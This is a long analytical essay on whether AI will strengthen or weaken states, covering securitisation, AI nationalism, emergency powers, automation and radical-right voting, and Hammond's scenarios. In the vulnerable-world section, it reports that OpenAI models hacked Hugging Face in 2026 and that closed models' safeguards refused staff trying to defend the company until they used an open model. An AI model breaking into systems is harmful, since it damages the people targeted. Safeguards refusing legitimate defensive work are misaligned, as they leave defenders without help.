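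Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied whether AI could help people accept decisions they disagree with. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences related to a policy, and a display showed them alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people encountered decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, had more trust, and understood other people's views better.

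The sample was small, and feelings about a decision in an experiment may not last as long as anger about a real tax or a new motorway. The result could also be useful to an autocrat, because the display made decisions more acceptable without giving anyone the power to change them. A government could collect people's experiences, show them to everyone and then do what it had already planned. China's village elections suggest a limit to how well this would work, since they did little to raise trust where villagers had no real choice.

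## Rivalry and danger as grounds for central authority

People also accept more government when they are afraid. Voters who believe that China is about to win an AI race, or that a terrorist could use AI to make a new virus, may agree to powers they would normally refuse. Fear of a foreign rival can strengthen nationalism as well as the state, whereas fear of terrorists or of AI itself gives people less reason to put their own nation first.

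### How a technology becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this process, called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitisation begins when officials say that something threatens the nation's survival and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the public or the legislature accepts this, the government can take measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as secret spending or detention without trial. Most of the new powers go to the executive, because it can act faster than a parliament.

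Officials can securitise a danger whether it is real or imaginary. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that warnings about abstract threats meet little resistance because few people have experience that contradicts them. It counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a case of successful securitisation. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), the impulse to securitise AI is global, but the United States, the European Union and China act on it through very different institutions.

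After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 51 to 90 per cent within two weeks. Within seven weeks of the attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. By late 2008 Bush's approval had fallen to about 25 per cent, but most of the act was still in force, so the power the government gained through public fear had outlasted its gain in legitimacy.

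### AI nationalism from 2018 to 2026

In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted that machine learning would change economies and armies so much that governments would have to compete over it. He listed nine things a government could do, starting with the most common. Funding research and setting standards were near the top, while blocking foreign takeovers and nationalising companies were near the bottom. He expected governments to move down the list.

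Some of the state intervention that Hogarth predicted has happened. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. But it also brought competition cases against Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023, although Hogarth had predicted that it would not, because it would want both companies strong against China.

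Hogarth considered nationalism dangerous and wanted AI to become a global public good. He thought that in the meantime smaller countries should protect their AI companies to give themselves some influence over international rules. In *The birth of AI nationalism*, Spence (2019) expected the rivalry to make governments "stronger before they become weaker", because only the state has the resources and legitimacy to use AI broadly.

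American officials have often compared AI to the atomic bomb. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China gave as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), the news site MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. A year later President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) described a "race for global technology dominance" and called for an effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project.

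The order is much more modest than the Manhattan Project, which by Hogarth's figures employed more than 100,000 people within three years. It directs the Energy Department to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for training AI models, and it invites companies and universities to take part. It depends on money from Congress and creates no emergency powers.

China's government has steered its industry more directly. In 2017, when it already had a national fund for chipmakers, it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Hogarth reported that it was also assigning fields to particular companies, such as medical imaging to Tencent and self-driving cars to Baidu.

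Critics object to describing AI competition as a race. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, says arms-race rhetoric treats AI as a winner-take-all contest between countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to regard AI competition overall as an arms race, because AI has many uses and is not a specific weapon. Better hospital software in one country, for example, does not harm its neighbours. Scholars do accept that an arms race in military AI is possible, and officials can use military competition to justify control over other uses of AI.

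### Whether race talk changes public opinion

Costigan argues in *Why Do We Need AGI?* that the American right is trying to tie the need for AGI to the idea that China is an existential threat. There is little evidence that these politicians are persuading people.

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe showed some participants a news article in favor of heavy US investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The first article had little effect on people's views, but the warning reduced support for spending more on military AI. On average, participants weakly agreed both with investing more and with cooperating with China, and many saw no conflict between the two. The survey did not measure views on state control of AI, and attitudes to both AI and China may have changed since.

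*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined who people want in charge of AI. People in seven countries chose between AI policies whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature matters. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, but also international rules to national ones. People who saw AI as a high risk favoured regulation more, while trust in government made no difference.

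These results suggest that fear of AI builds more support for public control than for nationalism. Neither study tested whether talk of an AI race makes people more willing to give their own government exceptional powers. A serious attack using AI might change opinion far more than a news article does.

### Ngo's case for right-wing ideas

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2025), in *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics*, argues that three ideas from the right would help people keep control of their future:

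- **Asymmetry.** Ngo agrees with the philosopher Nathan Cofnas that left-wing egalitarianism depends on a taboo about differences in ability between groups. Ngo expects much larger differences between ordinary people and those who use AI best, have brain implants or have engineered genes, as well as AIs themselves. Societies should therefore be designed to work without assuming that everyone is alike.
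- **Protectionism.** A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one gets richer, but may lose control of its affairs. Ngo thinks the whole human economy will soon be in the small country's position, facing companies that AIs run. Trade barriers would slow growth, but people would already be much richer and could better supervise what AIs did within their borders.
- **National conservatism.** A fully automated country could flourish without benefiting any of its people. Ngo wants governments to state whose interests they serve, and thinks China's does this well, although he rejects its censorship as a model for the West.

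One reader objected that the claims about race behind Cofnas's work were bogus science and that Ngo's argument didn't need them. Another pointed out that much smaller industrial countries came to dominate Qing China after it restricted trade. Ngo answers this kind of worry by arguing that the United States and China together could deter everyone else from letting power-seeking AIs loose, so his protectionism depends on the two rivals trusting each other.

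A defender of liberalism argued that other systems rely on coercion and so lose legitimacy as disagreements become more serious. One reply was that liberalism lets people with different values live together because they gain from trading with one another, and they may have nothing to trade once AI does all the work. An Australian reader feared that if America had the only AGI, it would serve its own citizens and do terrible harm to everyone else. Someone else suggested a compromise in which a government puts its citizens first but still tries to benefit all people.

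Ngo recommends nationalism but does not predict it. A commenter on the essay asked how these ideas would reach policymakers, and the essay offers no evidence that voters want them. Its nationalism also differs from the kind in speeches about beating China, because it gives people a reason to oppose the AI race if their country could win while its citizens end up worse off.

### The vulnerable world

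The best-known argument that dangerous technology requires strong policing is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world of 8 billion would contain 800 of them. If the police stopped 99 per cent of them, eight cities would still be lost.

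Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom did not recommend building this system, and warned that even preparing one would be risky because someone could use it for tyranny.

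AI could make the hypothesis true by helping amateurs design a deadly virus. But the amateurs would still need equipment and materials, so a government might do better to control the sale of synthetic DNA than to watch everyone. Restricting AI can also weaken defence. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, and they then used an open Chinese model.

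Bostrom's argument supports a strong state but not nationalism, because a virus made in one country can kill people in every country. Some writers use similar reasoning to call for public ownership of AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A few months earlier, Adam Thierer argued against government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution has produced calls for such control.

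### Emergency powers that last

A 2025 article in the magazine New Humanist warns that "panics fade, but laws linger." It accepts that governments may have to act against dangerous AI, but argues that courts should be able to review the resulting laws and that the laws should expire unless legislators renew them. It notes that even the EU's AI Act, which went through a full democratic process, has periodic reviews but no firm expiry date.

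In 1973 a US Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933, and that about 470 laws gave the president special powers in an emergency. Congress tightened the rules in 1976, but presidents have renewed one emergency, declared over Iran in 1979, every year for more than four decades.

Emergency powers sometimes end. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939, and people still had to carry them five years after the Second World War. In December 1950 a driver, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman. Judges upheld his conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime law in peacetime, and a new government abolished the cards in 1952.

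Everyone in Britain knew that the war was over, but nobody can announce the end of the danger from AI-made weapons, because people can't unlearn how to make them. A government could therefore be sincere in defending its powers indefinitely.

### The garrison state

The political scientist Harold Lasswell warned in *The Garrison State* (1941) that lasting military danger could bring "specialists on violence" to power. Aircraft had put whole populations at risk, so rulers could claim that everyone's work and opinions mattered to defence. These rulers would direct the economy, compel people to work and replace real elections with displays of support.

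The Cold War was a good test of this prediction. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), Aaron Friedberg asked why more than 40 years of rivalry with a nuclear-armed enemy had not turned the United States into a garrison state. He answered that Americans distrusted central power and that their political institutions gave opponents many chances to block it. Congress rejected universal military training, taxpayers resisted higher taxes, and the armed forces came to buy most weapons from private firms instead of making them in government arsenals. Defence spending fell from about 14 per cent of national income in 1953 to about 5 per cent in the late 1970s. Friedberg argued that this restraint helped the United States win, because its economy stayed productive while the Soviet Union exhausted itself.

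Rivalry over AI need not produce a garrison state either, and the Genesis Mission's reliance on private partners fits Friedberg's account. But the Cold War still left the United States with large secret agencies, and the FBI spied on Martin Luther King. Opponents of central power were also strong partly because the government needed willing taxpayers and soldiers. Automated weapons and an automated economy could weaken such opponents by reducing that need.

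### Growth of government after the world wars

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises have a ratchet effect on government, which grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis.

Spending figures only partly support this. US federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to more than 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1948. Wartime changes to taxation lasted longer. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. In 1943 the government began making employers deduct the tax from wages, and they still do. Governments also grew for reasons other than war. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars, yet by 1980 its government spent a larger share of national income than Britain's did.

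AI systems built for an emergency could be especially likely to stay in use after it ends. Governments have strong reasons to disband a mass army, because it is expensive and its soldiers want to go home, but a database that links everyone's messages, purchases and movements costs little to keep once it works.

War also made central planning more popular in Britain. In July 1945 voters removed Winston Churchill, who had led them to victory, and elected Labour, which had promised to nationalise coal, railways and other industries. Many thought a state able to organise a war could also organise housing and health care. A government that visibly protected people from AI-made weapons might likewise increase support for a powerful central state, even if voters then chose other people to run it.

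### Nuclear weapons and the presidency

Nuclear weapons concentrated the decision to use force more than any earlier weapon had. The American president alone can order their use, and a missile can reach its target in half an hour. The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that this authority expanded the president's power in general. He saw the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from almost all of Congress, as the model for later secret programmes. People also came to defer to a president who might have to decide the nation's survival in minutes.

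Elaine Scarry argued in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons remove two kinds of consent to war, from Congress and from soldiers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last did in 1942, and a large war used to need many soldiers willing to fight it. A president can start a nuclear war without a declaration from Congress or many willing soldiers.

But launch authority did not give presidents control at home. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and he gave them back. President Nixon had sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but he still had to resign in 1974. Presidents have also fought undeclared wars with conventional weapons, which suggests that a large standing army weakened Congress at least as much as nuclear weapons did.

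Nuclear weapons do not require one person to decide on their use. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that some other nuclear powers involve more than one person in the decision. The U.S. president still has sole authority, although polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority and members of Congress have proposed limiting it.

Gibbons sees a similar concentration in AI companies, whose chief executives decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. AI could also give presidents a new version of the argument that they must decide alone because there is no time to consult others. If a cyberattack leaves only seconds to respond, no committee can meet, and software has to act on preset rules. A legislature could vote on those rules in advance, but only if the executive branch did not keep them secret.

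### Shared danger and agreement

Danger can also bring rivals together. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962. The next year they set up a direct line between their governments and, with Britain, banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

Talks between the United States and China have slowly begun to follow this pattern. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Days later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

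The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account mentions Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no military agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how such an agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

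The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead. China is also building its own coalition. Roytburg reports that 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, belong to the AI cooperation organisation China launched in July.

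A stronger international agreement on AI could weaken nationalism and still give states more power at home. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and then find ways to check that others keep their promises. To enforce such a ban, each government would have to inspect its own laboratories and data centres much more closely.

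Western Europe went further after the Second World War. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that none could secretly prepare for another war. But West Germany had been defeated and occupied, and all six countries faced a threat from the Soviet Union. The United States and China share no such threat, unless they come to see dangerous AI as one.

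## Job loss, public anger and nationalist politics

AI could also push voters towards nationalism and a stronger state by threatening their jobs. People who lose work or social standing to AI, or expect to, would stop trusting the government, blame elites or foreigners, and vote for leaders who promise protection. Those leaders would then extend the state's power. Researchers have tested most of these steps for industrial robots but only some for AI.

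| Step | Industrial robots | AI, by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take jobs or status | Good evidence for some regions and workers | Mixed evidence, mostly about young workers |
| People lose trust in government | Good evidence | Experiments in two countries |
| They blame elites or foreigners | Some evidence | Attacks on AI executives in US politics |
| They vote for nationalists | Good evidence | No clear evidence |
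| The winners strengthen the state | Little evidence | No evidence |

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Firms buy more robots when business is good, and voters may then be kinder to established parties, so comparing places with many and few robots could mislead. The researchers therefore calculated each region's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before the robots arrived and the number of robots each industry later added nationally. If 20 per cent of a region's workers made cars, and the country's carmakers added 10 robots per 1,000 workers, cars contributed 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure. To remove the influence of national politics and business cycles, they predicted each industry's robot purchases from purchases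 by the same industry in other countries.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of only 5.7 per cent.

Every region has both winners and losers from automation, so Anelli and colleagues also estimated the exposure of about 100,000 individual voters. They used age, sex, education and region to predict what job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, and how easily a machine could do it. Current jobs would have been misleading, because a car worker who lost a job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would seem safe from automation. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), found a large effect. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports that voters at the 75th percentile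 of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to choose the radical right than those at the 25th. Average support was about 5 per cent.

More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with how democracy worked in their country. But this measure would count many less educated men as exposed, and they may support the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. When the 2019 study accounted for occupational class, values and views on gay rights, the effect on radical-right voting fell by about a quarter but remained clear.

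### Robots and the 2016 US election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked in *Political machinery* whether robots decided the 2016 US presidential election. They compared the increase in robots in 3,108 US counties between 2011 and 2015 with how much better Donald Trump did there in 2016 than Mitt Romney had in 2012.

Each extra robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a gain for Trump of 2 percentage points. The gain shrank to 0.5 points after accounting for education, race, unemployment, Chinese imports and differences between states. Using each area's industries in 1980 to separate the effect of robots from more recent local problems gave an estimate of 1.3 points. A method based on robot purchases in Europe gave no usable estimate with all these controls.

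Using the 1.3-point estimate, Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and so the presidency, if robot use had barely grown. She would have won Pennsylvania by 0.01 percentage points. With the 0.5-point estimate, she would have won only Michigan of the three, and Trump would still have won the election. The study is therefore better evidence that robot use helped Trump than that it decided the election.

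### Why the anger turned right

In 2016, Trump promised to bring back factory and mining jobs and blamed their loss on trade deals, but he barely mentioned technology. Yet in a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35 per cent of unemployed Americans who could work named technology as a reason they had no job, while 32 per cent named jobs going overseas.

People can also direct their anger about automation at immigrants. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose which workers a company should dismiss. Participants proposed dismissing more immigrants when the company was automating than when it was restructuring for no stated reason.

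In the European data, left-wing parties that favoured free trade lost votes and those that opposed it made no clear gain, even though workers at risk of automation say they want the government to reduce inequality. Anelli and colleagues suggest this happened because voters no longer believed promises of compensation, and because unions, which used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties, had shrunk. Piero Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the decline of unions was probably part of the reason, but that the team was still collecting data to test this.

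These studies provide more evidence about nationalism than about statism. The European study scored parties as nationalist if their manifestos supported the national way of life, traditional morality and law and order, and opposed multiculturalism. Many radical-right parties wanted protection from imports, but also promised low taxes and did not propose that the state run more of the economy.

### Fear before losses

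The 2026 employment data are mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring, because youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure.

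Fear of losing jobs to AI may affect politics even if few jobs are lost. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and those who did were less satisfied with democracy than those who did not. The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace workers reported a greater loss of trust in democracy than those who read that it would create jobs. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* notes that these effects appeared although AI had not yet had much effect on employment.

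The experiments can't show whether the gloomy text lowered trust or the cheerful one raised it, and the reaction may not last. People who read the gloomy text were also less willing to take part in politics about AI. That could lead to apathy, which would not help nationalists win elections. Granulo suggests in AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* that it may help to tell people that democratic choices can still shape how AI affects work.

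Many more voters may also fear losing their jobs than actually lose them. If AI took 3 per cent of jobs and 30 per cent of workers thought theirs might be next, ten times as many people would have a reason to be angry. The European robot study found some sign of this among people still working in jobs that robots could do, who also leaned towards the radical right.

### What money would not replace

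Governments could try to prevent this anger by paying people who lose their jobs, but pay is only part of what people get from work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money. A third valued it mainly for its purpose or the chance to learn, 23 per cent for the company of others and 17 per cent for status. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if the income were 120 per cent of their salary.

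Overall, workers who cared mainly about money had the most negative view of AI's political effects and the strongest wish to tear down existing institutions. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, those who valued work for other reasons showed the steepest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". These are correlations, and pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians. If Jacobs is right, a basic income would keep people out of poverty without fully restoring their trust in the government that pays it.

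### What parties say about AI and work

Radical-right parties gained support from the spread of robots, but so far they have not tried to gain it from fear of AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found 5,317 about AI and work. Among radical-right speeches that took a clear view, at least 80 per cent presented AI as an opportunity and about a third mentioned a threat (a speech could do both). About nine in ten radical-left speeches described a threat.

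The radical left was also the main supporter of restrictions on AI. Across all parties, 55 per cent of the proposals were for investing in AI or helping firms adopt it, 22 per cent for regulation, 21 per cent for training and only 2 per cent for compensating workers.

This is evidence against the claim that AI is already producing a nationalist politics of protection. However, AI and work still accounted for less than 1 per cent of speeches in 2026, and parties may change their position if many voters lose their jobs. The radical right could also benefit without mentioning AI, much as Trump benefited politically from the use of robots while talking about trade.

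### Botvinick's warning and the 2026 midterms

In the United States, anger at AI has crossed party lines. On 15 September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, organised the event.

Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, discusses their speeches in *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), published by Le Grand Continent. Botvinick warns that anger at AI could bring to power people who would use the technology to dominate everyone else. Botvinick welcomes public concern about AI safety and wants Congress to stop companies from competing by cutting corners, but thinks much of the American debate has become mere indignation at data centres and company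 bosses. Its main theme, in this account, is that a few corrupt oligarchs have captured the government and impose their will on "real Americans".

A leader who won an election by campaigning against the oligarchs who own AI companies might take control of those companies in the people's name. That leader would then control the tools of surveillance, persuasion and force that voters had feared the oligarchs would use. Supporters might accept the takeover as legitimate because it punished the people they blamed.

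*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) studies 51 populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900. Courts and the press typically became weaker under them, which left power more concentrated, and after 15 years income per person was about 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Advanced AI might allow a populist to avoid that loss of income, which would remove one of the usual reasons voters turn against such leaders.

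The midterm elections of November 2026 support a more hopeful view. Botvinick writes that the oligarchy theme dominated the campaign, yet the result was a setback for the president's party, with Democrats winning both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well, while the industry's groups did poorly. It judged strong AI legislation much more likely, although President Trump would have to sign it.

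Voters angry about AI helped elect a Congress that can check the president, and they may get regulation without giving anyone exceptional power. But Transformer found that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, and the war with Iran also hurt the Republicans. The election shows that power can change hands in the ordinary way even when voters are angry about AI. The United States did not have mass unemployment, however, so the election is only weak evidence of what would happen after it.

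### Polanyi and the two responses to industrialisation

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the best-known account of such a backlash in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that nineteenth-century governments tried to treat labour as a commodity whose price the market would set. Workers have to eat even if the price of their labour falls to nothing, so society protected itself with factory laws, unions, tariffs and social insurance. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the reaction against it a "double movement".

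The early gains from British industry went mostly to its owners. Frey and colleagues report that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages by only 14 per cent, while working hours rose by 20 per cent. Most workers couldn't vote, and some broke machines. The government sent troops against them and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death.

Social protection came later, and some of the politicians who introduced it were not democrats. Chancellor Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in Germany in 1883 while his government was banning socialist organisations. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions, and that these have since become almost too expensive to sustain, which now contributes to populism.

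Polanyi saw fascism as one response to the failure of the market economy. By the 1930s fascist Italy and Germany, the Soviet Union and Roosevelt's United States had all turned away from free markets, but only Roosevelt's government remained answerable to voters. The economic shock strengthened states almost everywhere, but its effect on democracy varied.

Sweden and Germany both had severe unemployment in the early 1930s. In 1933 Sweden's Social Democrats made a deal with the farmers' party, which accepted public works at normal wages in exchange for farm price supports. In Germany the governing coalition had collapsed in 1930 in a dispute over unemployment insurance. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, cut wages and benefits by emergency decree. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found in 2021 that the Nazi vote rose more where Brüning's tax rises and spending cuts hit harder.

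The Nazis drew votes from people with jobs as well as from the unemployed. *Climate of Hate*, a study of the far right in Germany, reviews conflicting research on the link between unemployment and Nazi support. One study linked unemployment to support for both the Nazis and the Communists in 1932, while another found a link to Nazi support in 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930. Gary King and colleagues argued in 2008 that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while people who had become poorer but still had work, such as small shopkeepers, turned to the Nazis. Their account fits the idea that fear of economic decline can affect votes as much as the decline itself.

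In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) compared 171 elections in 28 countries and found that the Depression helped the far right most where the slump lasted, democracy was new, extremist parties already had a foothold and small parties could easily win seats in parliament. The outcome also depended on politicians' decisions. The Nazis' share of the vote had fallen from 37 to 33 per cent by November 1932, but Hitler became chancellor two months later because conservative politicians thought they could control him.

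Most rich democracies are now much older than Germany's was in 1933, which should help them withstand mass unemployment. But radical-right parties already sit in many European parliaments, unions have weakened, and workers have less bargaining power when machines can do their jobs. Unemployment caused by advanced AI might also be permanent, unlike unemployment in the Depression.

Sweden's response would also be harder to repeat. Its public works gave people jobs at ordinary pay, which provided some of the purpose and status that Jacobs finds many workers value. A government with advanced AI could easily afford to pay people to build roads, but the work might give them less purpose and status because they would know that machines could do it better.

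## Companies, open models and the weakening of the state

Sweden's government could respond to mass unemployment in 1933 because it could raise money, hire people and keep its bargain with the farmers. Some researchers expect AI to weaken governments because private groups will adopt it faster than ministries. Others expect a few AI companies to become powerful enough to govern alongside the state or through it.

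### How a state could lose its hold

Bullock and colleagues describe two ways AI could push a free country out of the narrow corridor. If the state gains most from AI, it may become a "despotic Leviathan". If companies, activists and criminals gain more, the country may end up with an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

The path to an absent Leviathan starts with the public adopting AI faster than the government. Anyone can use a new model on the day it comes out, while government departments usually take much longer. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases a year, as many as people file, until AI makes lawsuits so cheap that people file 5,000. After a year, 4,000 cases are waiting, and anyone who sues the next day will wait four years for a hearing unless the court speeds up. People with urgent disputes would pay a private arbitrator instead. If people also turned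 to private policing and schools, they might ask why they should pay taxes to a government that did so little for them.

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) why competition may not improve a failing public service. Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though it was losing freight to trucks, because the customers most likely to demand improvements had left.

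But people can give up on a public service without rejecting the state. South Africa has more than half a million private security guards, far more than it has police officers. In 2024, after years of crime and power cuts, voters denied the governing party a majority for the first time since 1994. They blamed the party and used the state's elections to punish it.

Open models make the problem harder for governments. The owner of a closed model can cut off a criminal, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. However, governments can use open models too, and can usually afford far more chips to run them. A gang running ten copies of a model is a small threat to a tax office running 10,000, but a large one to an office that still works by hand. Open models also limit the power of AI companies, because customers who dislike a company's terms have an alternative.

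Governments have adapted to new kinds of private power before. Bullock and colleagues note that democracies responded to organised factory workers with social security and formal collective bargaining, but that took decades. The internet spread much faster, and several Arab governments fell in 2011 before they had learned to deal with protests organised online.

### Strong states and individual rights

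Samuel Hammond, who wrote the paper with Bullock and Krier, had already developed the argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond, a former anarchist, argues that individual rights have historically depended on strong central governments, whereas libertarians often assume that a weaker state means freer people. In medieval Europe, liberty largely meant a lord's freedom to run his own estate. Modern individual liberty came only after printing and better records had helped states grow strong enough to apply impersonal laws.

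American history supports the view that rights depend on a strong state. Federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South in 1877, and state governments and armed groups then took the vote away from most of them. After Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and sent federal officials to register voters, registration among Black adults in Mississippi rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent within three years. A strong state is not enough to secure rights, however, as the Soviet Union shows.

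Hammond gives three reasons to expect AI to weaken liberal governments compared with the rest of society. One draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because managing employees is often cheaper than bargaining with outsiders. Governments can also save people the cost of bargaining. If a factory's smoke does $20 of damage to each of 10,000 households, and negotiating costs each household $50, nobody will negotiate, so the government taxes the smoke. If AI agents could negotiate for ten cents per household, the households might not need the tax. But they would still need a court to enforce the agreement, and the factory might be able to afford a better negotiator.

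Another reason is that constitutional rights restrict governments more than companies. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, Americans could still refuse to testify against themselves in a criminal case. But an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face, which would make a law against compulsory lie detector tests very hard to enforce. The most intrusive monitoring would therefore move to private organisations. Finally, companies adopt AI faster than governments.

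But one of the studies Hammond cites supports the opposite conclusion. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the United States between 1817 and 1905, as railways and telegraph lines made it easier for politicians in Washington to supervise distant officials. The federal bureaucracy grew as a result. AI will also make supervision easier, so it could enlarge governments that are willing to use it.

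### A scenario to the 2040s

In Part III of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond imagines what would happen if the US government changed little while AI kept improving. Hammond presents the scenario as informed speculation to help with planning.

| Period | AI and the economy | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | AI writes most of the content online and cyberattacks spread | Countries rush to nationalise computing and telecoms infrastructure |
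| 2028–2031 | AI matches people at most tasks and office workers lose jobs | Washington regulates the leading AI companies, but wider reforms are too timid |
| 2032–2035 | Three people can build a company worth billions | Agencies lose track of the economy, tax revenue falls and private AI judges settle more disputes |
| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots become cheap | Neighbourhoods run their own surveillance, and federal agencies mostly manage contracts |
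| 2040 onwards | Some individuals are as powerful as today's big companies | Many cities become company towns, and the army concentrates on threats inside the country |

Hammond models this on the taxi trade. Cities used to license taxis and set their fares. Then companies such as Uber offered a better service, using customer ratings and tracking to control drivers. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to 10 per cent in five years. The companies took over much of the city's job of regulating drivers.

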